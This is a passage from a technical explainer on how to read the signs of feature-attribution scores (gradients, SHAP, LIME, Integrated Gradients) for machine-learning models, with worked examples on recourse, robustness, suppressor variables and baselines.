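At x = −0.1, the gradient score for σ(x²) is −0.05. By the 2|x| rule for this classifier, the sign is right for any change smaller than 0.2. Suppose the user can only raise the feature, as with age. The output falls from 0.502 to 0.500, then returns to its starting value at x = 0.1. Once she has raised the feature by 1.1, to x = 1, the output is 0.73 and the model accepts her. If she had taken the negative score as advice not to raise the feature, the model would have kept rejecting her.

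A user who could also lower the feature would need to lower it by only 0.82, so the sign here at least indicates the shorter route. With σ(x³ − x), the sign can indicate a direction in which the output never reaches 0.7. At x = −0.5, the output is 0.593 and the score is −0.06. Lowering x raises the output to at most 0.595, and lowering it further only reduces the output. To get past 0.7, the user must raise x by about 1.8, against the sign of the score.

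Both scores are locally faithful. The trouble is that acceptance lies much further away than the distance over which their signs hold.

### A conflict between recourse and stable scores

One might hope for a better attribution method that looks further ahead. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that every such method has to give up something. They consider two properties:

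- A method is *recourse sensitive* if its scores point from the user's input towards some input that would satisfy her, whenever one exists within a permitted distance δ and within her other constraints. If several exist, the scores may point to any of them, and if none exists, the scores may be anything.
- A method is *robust* if its scores vary continuously with the input, so that very similar users get very similar scores.

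A different class, a fixed increase in the output or a percentage increase can satisfy the user. The theorem is that for any permitted distance there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. Its conditions are mild. Satisfaction must depend only on the old and new outputs, some change in output must be able to satisfy a user who is not yet satisfied, and users must be free to move along some straight path longer than δ.

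The detector σ(x²) shows how the conflict arises. Let the permitted change be 1, with acceptance above 0.7 as before.

| Input x | Output after lowering x by 1 | Output after raising x by 1 | Which change leads to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.770 | 0.692 | lowering |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | either |
| 0.1 | 0.692 | 0.770 | raising |

A recourse-sensitive score has to be negative at −0.1 and positive at 0.1. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. But every user in between can reach acceptance by moving in at least one direction, and a score of zero doesn't indicate either direction.

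Gradient scoring is continuous for this classifier, so it must fail on recourse at some input, and it fails only at x = 0. But the scores near 0 are tiny, which can also mislead users. At x = 0.01 the score is 0.005, so a user could easily conclude that the feature hardly matters, although raising it by 0.92 would get her accepted.

For other models, the gradient fails over a whole interval. The model that Fokkema and colleagues construct for their proof, with δ = 1, has a constant output for x between −0.75 and 0.75. Outside this interval, the output changes steadily on each side and reaches a satisfying value at x = ±0.875. Everyone in the interval can reach a satisfying value by moving in at least one direction, but they all get a gradient score of zero.

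Whether the two properties conflict depends on δ, the size of the permitted change. For σ(x²) they conflict only when δ is between about 0.92 and 1.84. If δ is smaller, users near x = 0 cannot reach acceptance, so a score of zero is allowed there and gradient scoring has both properties. If δ is larger, every rejected user can succeed in both directions, so a method could have both properties by giving everyone a score of +1. Fokkema and colleagues find the same pattern with two features and a model that accepts points outside a circle of radius 1. In that case, no method has both properties when 1 ≤ δ < 2.

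By the theorem, scores for σ(x²) that always provide recourse must jump, even though the model is robust in the ordinary sense because its output is smooth and changes slowly. The theorem therefore also bears on the view of Potyka and colleagues that scores need to be robust only if the model is.

### Photographs without contrast

Fokkema and colleagues tested existing methods on an automatic check of profile pictures. The check squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the picture if the result is above a threshold equivalent to a difference of about 77 grey levels. It therefore accepts pictures in which the person is either much lighter or much darker than the background, as in σ(x²), where x is the difference in brightness.

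In one rejected picture, the person and the background were equally bright. Making the background darker would have fixed this, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave every pixel a score of zero. LIME, even when given the division of pixels into person and background, gave every pixel a large positive score. Changing the pixels according to those scores would brighten the whole picture and leave its contrast unchanged. SHAP's scores were equally unhelpful because they were slightly negative everywhere.

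For another rejected picture, which already had some contrast, the gradient methods pointed in a useful direction. These examples were picked to illustrate the theorem and do not measure how often the methods fail in practice.

### When both properties are possible

If they had to choose, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up robustness. A *counterfactual explanation*, which gives the nearest input that would satisfy the user, provides recourse but is not robust. For σ(x²), the advice changes direction at x = 0, so a user at x = −0.01 is told to lower the feature by 0.91, while a user at x = 0.01 is told to raise it by 0.91.

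In general, the advice can jump only at points that have two or more equally near satisfying inputs. For ordinary classification without constraints, these points have measure zero. Fokkema and colleagues warn that this should not reassure us, because all users close to such a point have near neighbours who get very different advice. The harm is modest in this example because both pieces of advice are correct, and the user at −0.01 could also succeed by raising the feature by 0.93. It would be greater if she spent a year following one piece of advice, drifted past the point where the advice changes, and then received the opposite advice.

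The jump cannot occur if the accepted inputs form a *convex* set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. The nearest accepted input is then unique and changes continuously with the user's features. Fokkema and colleagues prove that attributions pointing towards this input are both recourse sensitive and robust for any continuous model, provided that users can change their features freely.

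A non-monotonic risk with one healthy range is fairly harmless when gradient scores are used to advise which way to move. Suppose a patient's health risk is σ(x²), where x is her deviation from a healthy blood pressure, and she wants her risk to be at most 0.6. The acceptable values run from −0.64 to 0.64, which is a convex set, and moving towards 0 is always good advice. The gradient score gives the same advice, since she lowers her risk by moving against its sign. The score is zero only at x = 0, where her risk is already as low as possible. Problems arise when users want to be at either of two extremes, or when the desirable values are scattered, as popular neighbourhoods might be.

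A more general result covers users whose target depends on where they start. It requires the set of satisfying inputs to be closed and to change continuously with the user's position, and it guarantees continuous advice wherever the nearest satisfying input is unique. In one example, a model's output grows exponentially with distance from the origin, and users want to double it. The best advice is to move straight outwards by a fixed distance. Fokkema and colleagues remove the origin from the possible inputs to make this advice continuous. Two users on opposite sides of the origin can still be arbitrarily close together and get opposite advice, so continuity does not provide the benefit that motivated it.

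For a single feature, they give an exact condition. The users who need recourse and can get it must be divisible into two groups that do not touch, one that should raise the feature and one that should lower it. If the feature's values form an unbroken range, the groups must be separated by users who cannot get recourse or do not need it. Patients with healthy blood pressure form such a gap, but there is no gap for the detector with a permitted change of 1.

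Another way to handle a non-monotonic classifier is to change its features. With z = x² as the feature, the detector becomes the logistic regression σ(z), and the gradient score for z is positive everywhere. In the photograph example, the equivalent advice is to increase the contrast, which is easier to act on than a score for every pixel. But someone has to find a suitable feature, and the user has to work out how to change it. For blood pressure, an obvious choice is the distance from a healthy value, at least if the risk is the same on both sides, but it is hard to think of a suitable feature for latitude.

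### What averages hide

Analysts often average the scores of many individuals to describe a feature's overall effect. For inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average derivative of σ(x²) is 0, because the average derivative over an interval is the difference between the outputs at its two ends divided by its length, and the output is 0.731 at both ends. The average absolute derivative is 0.23, so the feature does affect the output for the typical individual.

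*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) warns that opposite effects can cancel in this way and falsely suggest that a feature has no influence. A non-zero average can also mislead. For inputs spread evenly from −1 to 2, the average derivative is 0.08, but the derivative is negative for a third of the inputs.

Averaging absolute values prevents cancellation but discards the signs. Averaging within groups can preserve them. For σ(x²), the average derivative is −0.23 for inputs from −1 to 0 and 0.23 for inputs from 0 to 1. Scholbeck and colleagues use a decision tree to find groups whose members have similar effects. In a model of Boston house prices, they measured the predicted effect of one extra room per home. The average effect over all districts was about $5,400, with a standard deviation of 68 per cent of that figure. In one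 of the four groups, with 113 districts, the average was about $6,800 and the standard deviation was 31 per cent of that. However, small changes in the data can make a decision tree choose very different groups.

Averaging whole curves can also hide effects. A *partial dependence curve* shows the average output over a population as one feature varies. In the household-finance model σ(ab), a is the change in interest rates. If half of the households are savers with b = 2 and half are borrowers with b = −2, the savers' outputs rise as a increases by exactly as much as the borrowers' outputs fall. The average output is therefore 0.5 at every value of a, and the partial dependence curve is flat, although every household's output depends strongly on a.

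### A stated change instead of a slope

The simplest replacement for the derivative is the change in output for a particular step. Scholbeck and colleagues call this a *forward marginal effect*:

C(x; xᵢ = xᵢ + h) − C(x).

Computing the exact effect of a one-unit change in a feature takes two runs of the model and no derivatives, so it also works for decision trees, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. *fmeffects* (Scholbeck, Heumann and colleagues, 2023) provides software for it. The argument for abandoning derivatives is that people tend to read them as the effect of a one-unit change anyway, so they might as well have the exact effect of that change, whose sign is correct by definition.

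The price is that the effect applies to that step only. At x = −0.5, the results for σ(x²) are:

| Increase in x | Change in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.062 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.169 |

An analyst who chose a step of 1 by default would report no effect. If the user has a definite change in mind, she should therefore choose the step. Otherwise, common choices are one unit or one standard deviation, and the result may depend heavily on which the analyst picks.

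Even a well-chosen step does not show how the output changes between its start and end. A user who sees +0.169 may expect a third of that gain from a third of the step, but at x = 0 her output is lower than when she started. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a *non-linearity measure*. It is 1 if the output follows a straight line between the start and the end of the step, and negative if that line fits the output worse than a constant does. For the step of 1.5 it is about −1.1, a clear sign that stopping partway is risky. Computing the measure requires extra runs of the model along the path, and the result does not distinguish a dip from a bump.

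Long steps can also take the model beyond its training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on values of x from −5 to 5. For inputs above 4, a step of 1 ended outside that range and the effects became erratic. They suggest shortening the step. A shorter step keeps the prediction reliable, but the result may no longer answer the user's question.

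A forward marginal effect can measure a step that changes several features together. In the earlier σ(ab) example, two changes raise the output separately but lower it together. Running the model with both changes gives a forward marginal effect of −0.25.

### Curves, sets and pairs

An *individual conditional expectation curve* plots the output against one feature, with the others fixed at the user's values. Every forward marginal effect for that feature is the difference in height between two points on the curve. For σ(x²), the user would see the dip at 0 and both points where the output crosses 0.7. She could then judge the effect of any change in this feature, including whether stopping early would leave her worse off.

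With 50 points per curve, 20 features require 1,000 runs of the model, which is usually feasible. But 20 curves take more effort to read than 20 signs, and the plots can miss a narrow ripple between points. A bigger limitation is that each curve varies one feature while holding the others fixed. A surface plot can show two features varying together, but this approach doesn't extend to ten.

A shorter explanation could list only the changes that work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting a set of attributions instead of a single one. At x = −0.1, the set would contain two changes, lowering the feature by 0.82 or raising it by 1.02, and a user who can only raise it would ignore the first.

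Sets also reduce the conflict with robustness. When the permitted change is 1, the set contains only "lower" for inputs below about −0.08, both options from there to about 0.08, and only "raise" above that. The set still changes abruptly at both points, but one option remains valid each time, so users just either side of the change share an option. With many features, the set can become too large to list. In the earlier example, every direction from the centre of the circle leads out of it, so the set would have to include them all.

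An attribution method could give each feature two signs, one for the effect of raising it and one for the effect of lowering it. At the minimum of σ(x²), both signs would be positive, because moving x in either direction increases the output. The signs would have to be computed from small finite steps, because the derivative there is zero.

Potyka and colleagues mention a different extension, which uses second derivatives to score pairs of features. The *Hessian matrix* lists these derivatives for every pair, including each feature paired with itself. At x = 0, σ(x²) has a first derivative of 0 and a second derivative of 0.5, which identifies the point as a minimum. At x = −0.5, the second-order forecast for an increase of h is

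0.562 − 0.246h + 0.231h².

For h = 1.5, the forecast is 0.71, close to the true 0.73, so it correctly predicts that the output will turn upwards. The scores for pairs matter most when features interact. At a = b = 0, both features of σ(ab) have a gradient score of zero, but the score for the pair is 0.25. The resulting forecast, 0.5 + 0.25ab, gives 0.75 at a = b = 1, where the true output is 0.73.

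These forecasts are still reliable only near the starting input. When σ(ab) moves from a = 1, b = −1 to a = −2, b = 2, the second-order forecast is 1.31, which is impossible because σ never exceeds 1. The true output is 0.018. A quadratic forecast can also turn only once along any line, so it cannot follow demand across a whole city. The number of scores also grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 28 features has 406 different second derivatives, and Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation becomes longer and takes much more computation.

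### Asking the model directly

If the user's question is precise enough, the bank can answer it by running the model on the changes she is considering. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) recommend repeated queries like these over more elaborate attribution methods once the task is clearly defined. For the user at x = −0.1 who can only raise the feature, the bank could test increases of 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The eleventh test, at x = 1, is the first to give an output above 0.7.

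This approach needs no assumption about the shape of the output, and it works within the user's constraints. However, the bank has to know those constraints, and the answer is useless for any other question. Testing joint changes takes the most computation. With ten values per feature, testing every combination takes 1,000 runs for three features and ten billion for ten, so in practice the search has to focus on a few plausible changes.

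A search can also miss an accepted input between two tested values, but a bound on the derivative limits this risk. The slope of σ(x²) is never steeper than 0.4, so between two tests 0.1 apart, the output can exceed the higher result by at most 0.02. If every test gives less than 0.68, the bank can rule out acceptance anywhere between the tested values.

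## How the sign depends on the chosen output and features

A gradient score depends on which of the model's outputs is used and how the other features are treated, which a bank must also decide before it tests a proposed change on its model. Propositions 1 and 2 guarantee the score's sign only for the function that was differentiated, and only with respect to that function's inputs. A user who has a different output in mind, or who expects other features to change too, can misinterpret the sign even when it is correct.

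### Logits and probabilities

A neural network with several classes usually computes a raw score for each class first, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_l = e^(z_l) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The guarantees of Potyka and colleagues apply to the probability. But Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a raw score to make their saliency maps, and Sarpong and Commey explain the logit in multi-class problems.

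To compare the two, write ∂ for the partial derivative with respect to one feature. Taking the logarithm of p_l and differentiating gives

∂ log p_l = ∂z_l − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k.

The left side also equals ∂p_l / p_l, so

∂p_l = p_l (∂z_l − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k).

A class gains probability only if its logit's derivative is greater than the average of all the logits' derivatives, weighted by the probabilities.

Suppose two classes have logits x and 3x. At x = 0, both probabilities are 0.5 and the logits have derivatives 1 and 3, which average 2. The derivative of the first class's probability is 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. Raising x raises the first class's logit but lowers its probability, because the other logit rises faster. Proposition 1 holds for both functions, since the sign of each derivative correctly gives the direction in which that function changes.

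Using the log-probability instead of the probability doesn't change the sign of the derivative, because it only divides ∂p_l by the positive number p_l. But networks often learn by minimising −log p_l, and the gradient of this loss has the opposite sign. Anyone who reuses the training code to compute scores therefore has to reverse the sign.

With three classes, a class's logit can also be monotonic in a feature when its probability is not. Suppose a model sorts patients into low, medium and high risk, with logits 0, x and 2x. The table shows the results for medium risk.

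| x | Probability | Derivative of the logit | Derivative of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.141 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.141 |

In a three-class logistic regression that predicts low, medium or high risk from a feature x, the probability of medium risk first rises with x as low risk becomes less likely, then falls as high risk becomes more likely. Every logit is linear in x, but only the probabilities of low and high risk have derivatives that keep the same sign at every x. Logistic regression guarantees that every class probability is monotonic only when there are two classes.

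Even the sign of the probability's derivative may not tell a user whether raising a feature will make the model choose the class she wants. Suppose classes A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and their logits are linear in the feature with slopes 2, 3 and 0. The derivatives of the probabilities of A and B are 0.15 and 0.45. Raising the feature by 0.1 makes A more probable, but B becomes the most probable class.

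Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a more basic problem with logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by e^(g(x)), so no probability changes. But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. In the two-class example, subtracting 2x from both logits turns x and 3x into −x and x, so the derivative of the first logit changes from 1 to −1.

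Adding the same function g of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients but leaves the output probabilities identical at every input, so no test of the predictions could show which logit gradient to believe. This is worse than adding a small ripple to a classifier, which changes its outputs slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit gradients are best avoided for interpretation. The difference between two logits is still meaningful because g cancels out. It equals log(p₁/p₂), so the sign of its derivative shows which of the two classes gains on the other as the feature increases.

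Logit gradients highlight sensible pixels in ordinary networks, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit may also act as a rough model of what images of its class look like. To test this, they trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained with a penalty that brings this implicit model closer to real photographs, and the other with a penalty that does the opposite. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value and measured the remaining accuracy. Gradients from the first network worked better than those from an ordinary network, even for explaining the ordinary network itself, and gradients from the second worked worst.

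The first penalty made the gradients look better but reduced accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. The result suggests that a logit gradient partly describes typical members of a class, which is different from describing how the network chooses between classes.

### Which features stay fixed

Because a partial derivative holds the other features fixed, it depends on what those features are. Suppose a bank scores applicants by f = a − 2b, where a is income and b is spending. The score for income is 1. Now suppose the bank replaces spending with overspending, c = b − a. Substituting b = a + c gives

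f = −a − 2c,

and the score for income is −1. The model has not changed, because every applicant gets the same f as before.

For an applicant with a = 3 and b = 2, f is −1. If her income rises to 4 and her spending stays at 2, f rises to 0. If her overspending stays at −1 instead, her spending must rise to 3, and f falls to −2. Both versions of the model are monotonic, so by Proposition 2 each sign is right for any change in income, as long as the other feature in that version stays fixed.

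Changing a feature's unit cannot reverse a sign in this way, because it doesn't change what it means for the other features to stay fixed. Mixing features, however, can produce any score. If c = b − ka for some number k, the score for income becomes 1 − 2k, which is positive, zero or negative depending on k. The feature whose definition changed keeps its score of −2 for every k.

Taken as a whole, the two sets of scores still give the same change in the output. If income and spending both rise by 1, the original scores give a change of 1 − 2 = −1. Overspending stays the same, so the new scores also give −1. Only the meaning of a single score's sign depends on the choice of features.

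The choice of features matters in practice because banks often compute some features from others. Suppose a model takes income a and the ratio r of debts to income, with f = −0.2a − 4r. The score for income is negative. But if an applicant with an income of 2 and debts of 2 gets a raise to 3 and her debts stay the same, r falls from 1 to 0.67 and f rises from −4.4 to −3.3. The negative score holds r fixed, so it describes someone whose debts grow in proportion to her income. To find out how a raise alone would affect this applicant, the bank should treat the calculation of the ratio as part of the model and differentiate with respect to income and debts. At her current income and debts, the derivative with respect to income is −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, so a small raise would increase f.

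### Suppressor variables

People also misread signs when they take them to describe the data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording. One contains the signal of interest s mixed with noise d from the heartbeat, and the other contains only the noise:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

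The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so x₂ gets a negative score as large as x₁'s positive one. This score is faithful, but x₂ is a suppressor, a feature that only helps the model cancel noise. Its negative score therefore doesn't mean that activity in this channel goes with a weaker signal.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will then adjust blood pressure for age. If high pressure indicates the disease, the same reading is less alarming in an older patient, so age gets a negative score even though older patients do not have the disease less often.

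The misleading score may also be the largest. In another example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, the best linear classifier gives a channel with no class information twice the weight of the informative one, and both weights are positive. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the informative channel alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum of both, so including the uninformative channel improves the classifier.

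Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the weights for a more general case. The noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ contains the signal. The best classifier weights the two features in the ratio

1 : −c s₁/s₂.

The sign for x₂ is therefore the opposite of the sign of c and depends only on how the noise in the two features is related. In the same analysis, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations also involve the suppressor, so this is not specific to gradients.

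A feature's gradient score can have the opposite sign to its association with the output. If x₁ = s + d and x₂ = 0.1s + d, then x₁ − x₂ = 0.9s, and the model that recovers s is f = (x₁ − x₂)/0.9. Higher values of x₂ go with higher values of s, but the score for x₂ is about −1.11.

In non-linear models, a suppressor's sign can vary between inputs. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, study a case with two independent signals and three features:

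x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The class depends on the sign of the product s₁s₂, which a model can recover as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The derivative of this product with respect to the suppressor x₃ is s₁ − s₂. Its gradient score is therefore 1 when s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, and −1 when the two values are swapped, although the product is 2 in both cases.

### True to the model or true to the data

Some researchers conclude that such scores are wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Doctors who check whether a model relies on features they know to be relevant, for instance, could reject an excellent model because age has a large score. Auditors face a similar difficulty, since a model may use a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from the other features,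 which also produces a non-zero score.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing the weights with an *activation pattern*, which for a single output is proportional to the covariance between each feature and that output. In the heartbeat example, the covariance is the variance of s for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear models by computing each feature's covariance with the output of a local linear approximation of the model, giving more weight to cases near the input. They use this output instead of the true outcome because covariances with the true outcome would explain the task rather than the model.

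Their derivation gives the suppressor x₃ a score of exactly zero for any such weighting, but it uses whole-population covariances, and giving nearby cases more weight changes the covariances. With a Gaussian weighting, the score is exactly zero only in the limit where all cases count equally. In a very small neighbourhood, the pattern becomes proportional to the gradient again. In their simulation, the suppressor's score was close to zero.

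The opposite view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. If the sensor for x₂ drifts upwards by 1 while x₁ stays the same, f falls by 1. An engineer who saw a score of zero for x₂ would have no warning. An activation pattern also changes when the population changes, even if the model does not.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between two versions of SHAP, one that breaks the correlations between features and one that respects them, depends on the application. For a linear model, the first gives a feature no credit if its weight is zero, just as gradient scoring does. The second can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. For example, it gave credit to body mass index in a model that predicts death within five years from four features of 25,535 Americans, although body mass index was not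 an input, because it is correlated with features that were. Such credit would be useless to someone who wants to change the prediction, but it could help an auditor discover that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute.

The mortality model also gives systolic blood pressure a negative weight, so its predicted mortality falls as blood pressure rises if age, income and waist circumference stay fixed. This does not imply that people with high blood pressure died less often, since older people tend to have both higher blood pressure and higher mortality.

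For their loan example, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features using two versions of SHAP, one that accounts for correlations between features and one that ignores them. For each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, in order. The predicted risk fell much further with the version that ignores correlations. The test favours it by design, because for a linear model that version ranks features by how much replacing each with its average changes the output. But the test does represent what a rejected applicant needs.

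The second example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. When the model was a sparse regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, the version of SHAP that respects correlations found more of the 40 genes than the other version. But the other version did about as well when used with a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to train a different model than to change the attribution method.

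If the features are independent, the two versions of SHAP agree, so Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. In the heartbeat example, this means using x₁ − x₂ and x₂ as the features. The first is s, so the model no longer depends on x₂, which gets a gradient score of zero. Finding such factors requires knowing how the data were generated.

### Neither gives a causal effect

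Scores that are true to the data describe associations, which are not causal effects either. The heartbeat example shows that these are separate questions, assuming that the heartbeat doesn't influence the brain signal.

| Question about x₂ | What happens to x₁ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone edits the recorded value of x₂? | stays fixed | falls by 1 per unit |
| Do recordings with higher x₂ have a higher output on average? | varies as in the data | no |
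| Does the output change if the heartbeat gets stronger? | rises with x₂ | no |
| Does the brain signal change if the heartbeat gets stronger? | rises with x₂ | no |

The plain gradient measures only how small edits to the input change the output. Editing an input is an intervention, so this effect is causal without any assumptions about how the data arose. Sarpong and Commey say that gradient-based methods measure associations, which become causal only under such assumptions, and this is right about effects in the world.

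A feature can pass both of the other tests and still have no causal effect on the outcome. Fever is associated with infection, and a model may correctly give it a positive score. A drug that lowers the fever would lower the predicted probability of infection without curing the patient. For this reason, *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns against using recourse advice to change the outcome itself.

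In lending, an applicant needs to know what would get her approved, while the bank needs to know whether she will repay. Suppose the number of credit cards has a negative score because people in financial trouble tend to open many. An applicant who closes two cards may get her loan, if closing them does not worsen another feature, such as the length of her credit history. The bank would be wrong to conclude that she has become more likely to repay it.

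## Why other attribution methods can give the opposite sign

If higher income always improves an applicant's chances in a loan model, the gradient score for income is positive, but an applicant who earns less than average may get a negative SHAP score for it. Both scores can be correct, because SHAP compares her income with other applicants' incomes, while the gradient describes the effect of a small change in her own. Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

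### Four methods and their formulas

In the formulas below, f is the model's output, x is the applicant's list of features, and x′ is a *baseline*, an input that the method compares x with.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, which gives a linear estimate of how much the output would drop if the feature went to zero. A positive score means that setting the feature to zero would lower the output, provided the slope stays constant between the feature's current value and zero. If the feature's value is negative, the score and the derivative have opposite signs.

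*Integrated Gradients* averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance the feature covers:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

According to Chen, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Under mild conditions on f, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). A positive score means that changing the feature from its baseline value to its present value raised the output.

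*SHAP*, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Start from a baseline, replace its features with the applicant's one at a time in random order, and record how much the output changes when feature i has its turn. SHAP averages this change over all orders and over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. With k features, the score is

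Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of features without i. Here v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others come from a random baseline. This is the version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features, which Bilodeau and colleagues describe as the most common in practice. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output, and a positive score means that having the applicant's value instead of a typical one raises the output on average.

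*LIME*, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no distant baseline. It draws random inputs z near x and finds the constant β₀ and the coefficients β that minimise

E[(β₀ + β·z − f(z))²] + λ‖β‖².

The last term discourages large coefficients. The coefficients are the scores, so a positive score means the output tends to rise with the feature among inputs near x.

LIME's sign can still differ from the derivative's. If the nearby inputs are x plus independent Gaussian noise, and λ = 0, each coefficient equals the average derivative over the noisy inputs. For f(x) = x³ − x at x = 0, the derivative is −1, but with noise of standard deviation s the coefficient is 3s² − 1, which is positive once s exceeds 0.58. The positive sign correctly predicts the direction in which f changes only when x changes by more than 1. Potyka and colleagues cite a proof that some versions of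 LIME converge to a smoothed gradient of this kind.

### Below-average features in a linear model

In a linear model f(x) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, replacing the baseline value x′ᵢ with xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), whatever the other features are. Averaging over the baselines gives the SHAP score

wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ).

Attribution methods that compare each feature with its mean give a feature with a positive weight a negative score whenever its value is below the mean. For example, take the sum 2a − b from the logistic regression, where a is income and b is debts, both in units of $10,000. Suppose the applicant has a = b = 1, and the baseline for Integrated Gradients is the average applicant, who has a = b = 2. Income then gets a negative score despite its positive weight.

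| Method | Score for income | Score for debts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 |
| LIME, with λ = 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −1 |
| SHAP | −2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | −2 | 1 |

Raising this applicant's income would raise the output, so the negative scores for income are not locally faithful. They are correct as a comparison with the average applicant, whose output is 2. This applicant's output is 1 because her low income lowers it by 2 and her low debts raise it by 1.

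The signs are also opposite for the probability σ(2a − b), which is 0.731 for her and 0.881 for the average applicant. The gradient is 0.393 for income and −0.197 for debts. With the average applicant as the only baseline, SHAP gives income −0.301 and debts 0.151, and Integrated Gradients gives almost the same scores, −0.299 and 0.150.

Gradient times input agrees with the gradient here only because both features are positive. If the bank records income and debts as deviations from the average, the applicant's values become −1 and −1, and her scores become −2 and 1, the same as her SHAP scores. The model's outputs and derivatives don't change. Analysts often centre data before training a network, and few would expect this to reverse the signs of an explanation.

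A SHAP score of zero also isn't enough, alone, to infer that a feature has no effect. In a linear model, a feature at its mean scores zero however large its weight is. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

### The objection from saturation

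The usual argument for a baseline is that a derivative can be zero even though the feature matters. Suppose a bank's score rises with income up to a limit, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). For an applicant with an income of 2, the derivative is zero, but with no income she would score 0 instead of 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives her income an attribution of 1. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies the method partly by the *Sensitivity* axiom, which requires a non-zero attribution for a feature that changes the prediction.

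In reply, Potyka and colleagues accept that a zero score may mislead at points where a feature's effect changes direction, such as x = 0 for the anomaly detector σ(x²), because the feature has an effect nearby. But a smooth model also has small derivatives close to such a point, so they consider the axiom more important for discrete features and models that are not smooth. They add that averaging derivatives can also mislead, because it suggests monotonic behaviour where there is none.

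For example, the detector's output is the same at x = −0.5 as at a baseline of 0.5, so Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of zero. But the derivative at x = −0.5 is −0.246, so any small change in x changes the output.

However, the reply does not cover plateaus. The flat part of min(x, 1) has no upper end, and a smooth model can have a wide plateau too. A derivative of zero correctly shows the applicant that a small raise would not help, but to learn why she was approved, or what would happen if she lost her job, she needs a comparison with a much lower income.

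### Opposite models with the same score

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user can learn about a model's behaviour near x from scores that depend on a baseline. Their main result, Theorem 3.3, covers every method with two properties:

- A *complete* method has scores that add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.
- A *linear* method, when f is a sum of separate functions of single features, gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

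SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on f.

The user sees only the scores and has to choose between two descriptions of what happens when one feature changes by up to δ, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". For each description, Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest rate at which she accepts it across all models for which it is true. If she tosses a coin, both rates are one half, and for any rule that ignores the scores they add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on complete and linear scores can achieve a higher sum.

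The theorem assumes that some baselines have feature values more than δ away from x, though a single training example can be enough. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that behave as described near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not.

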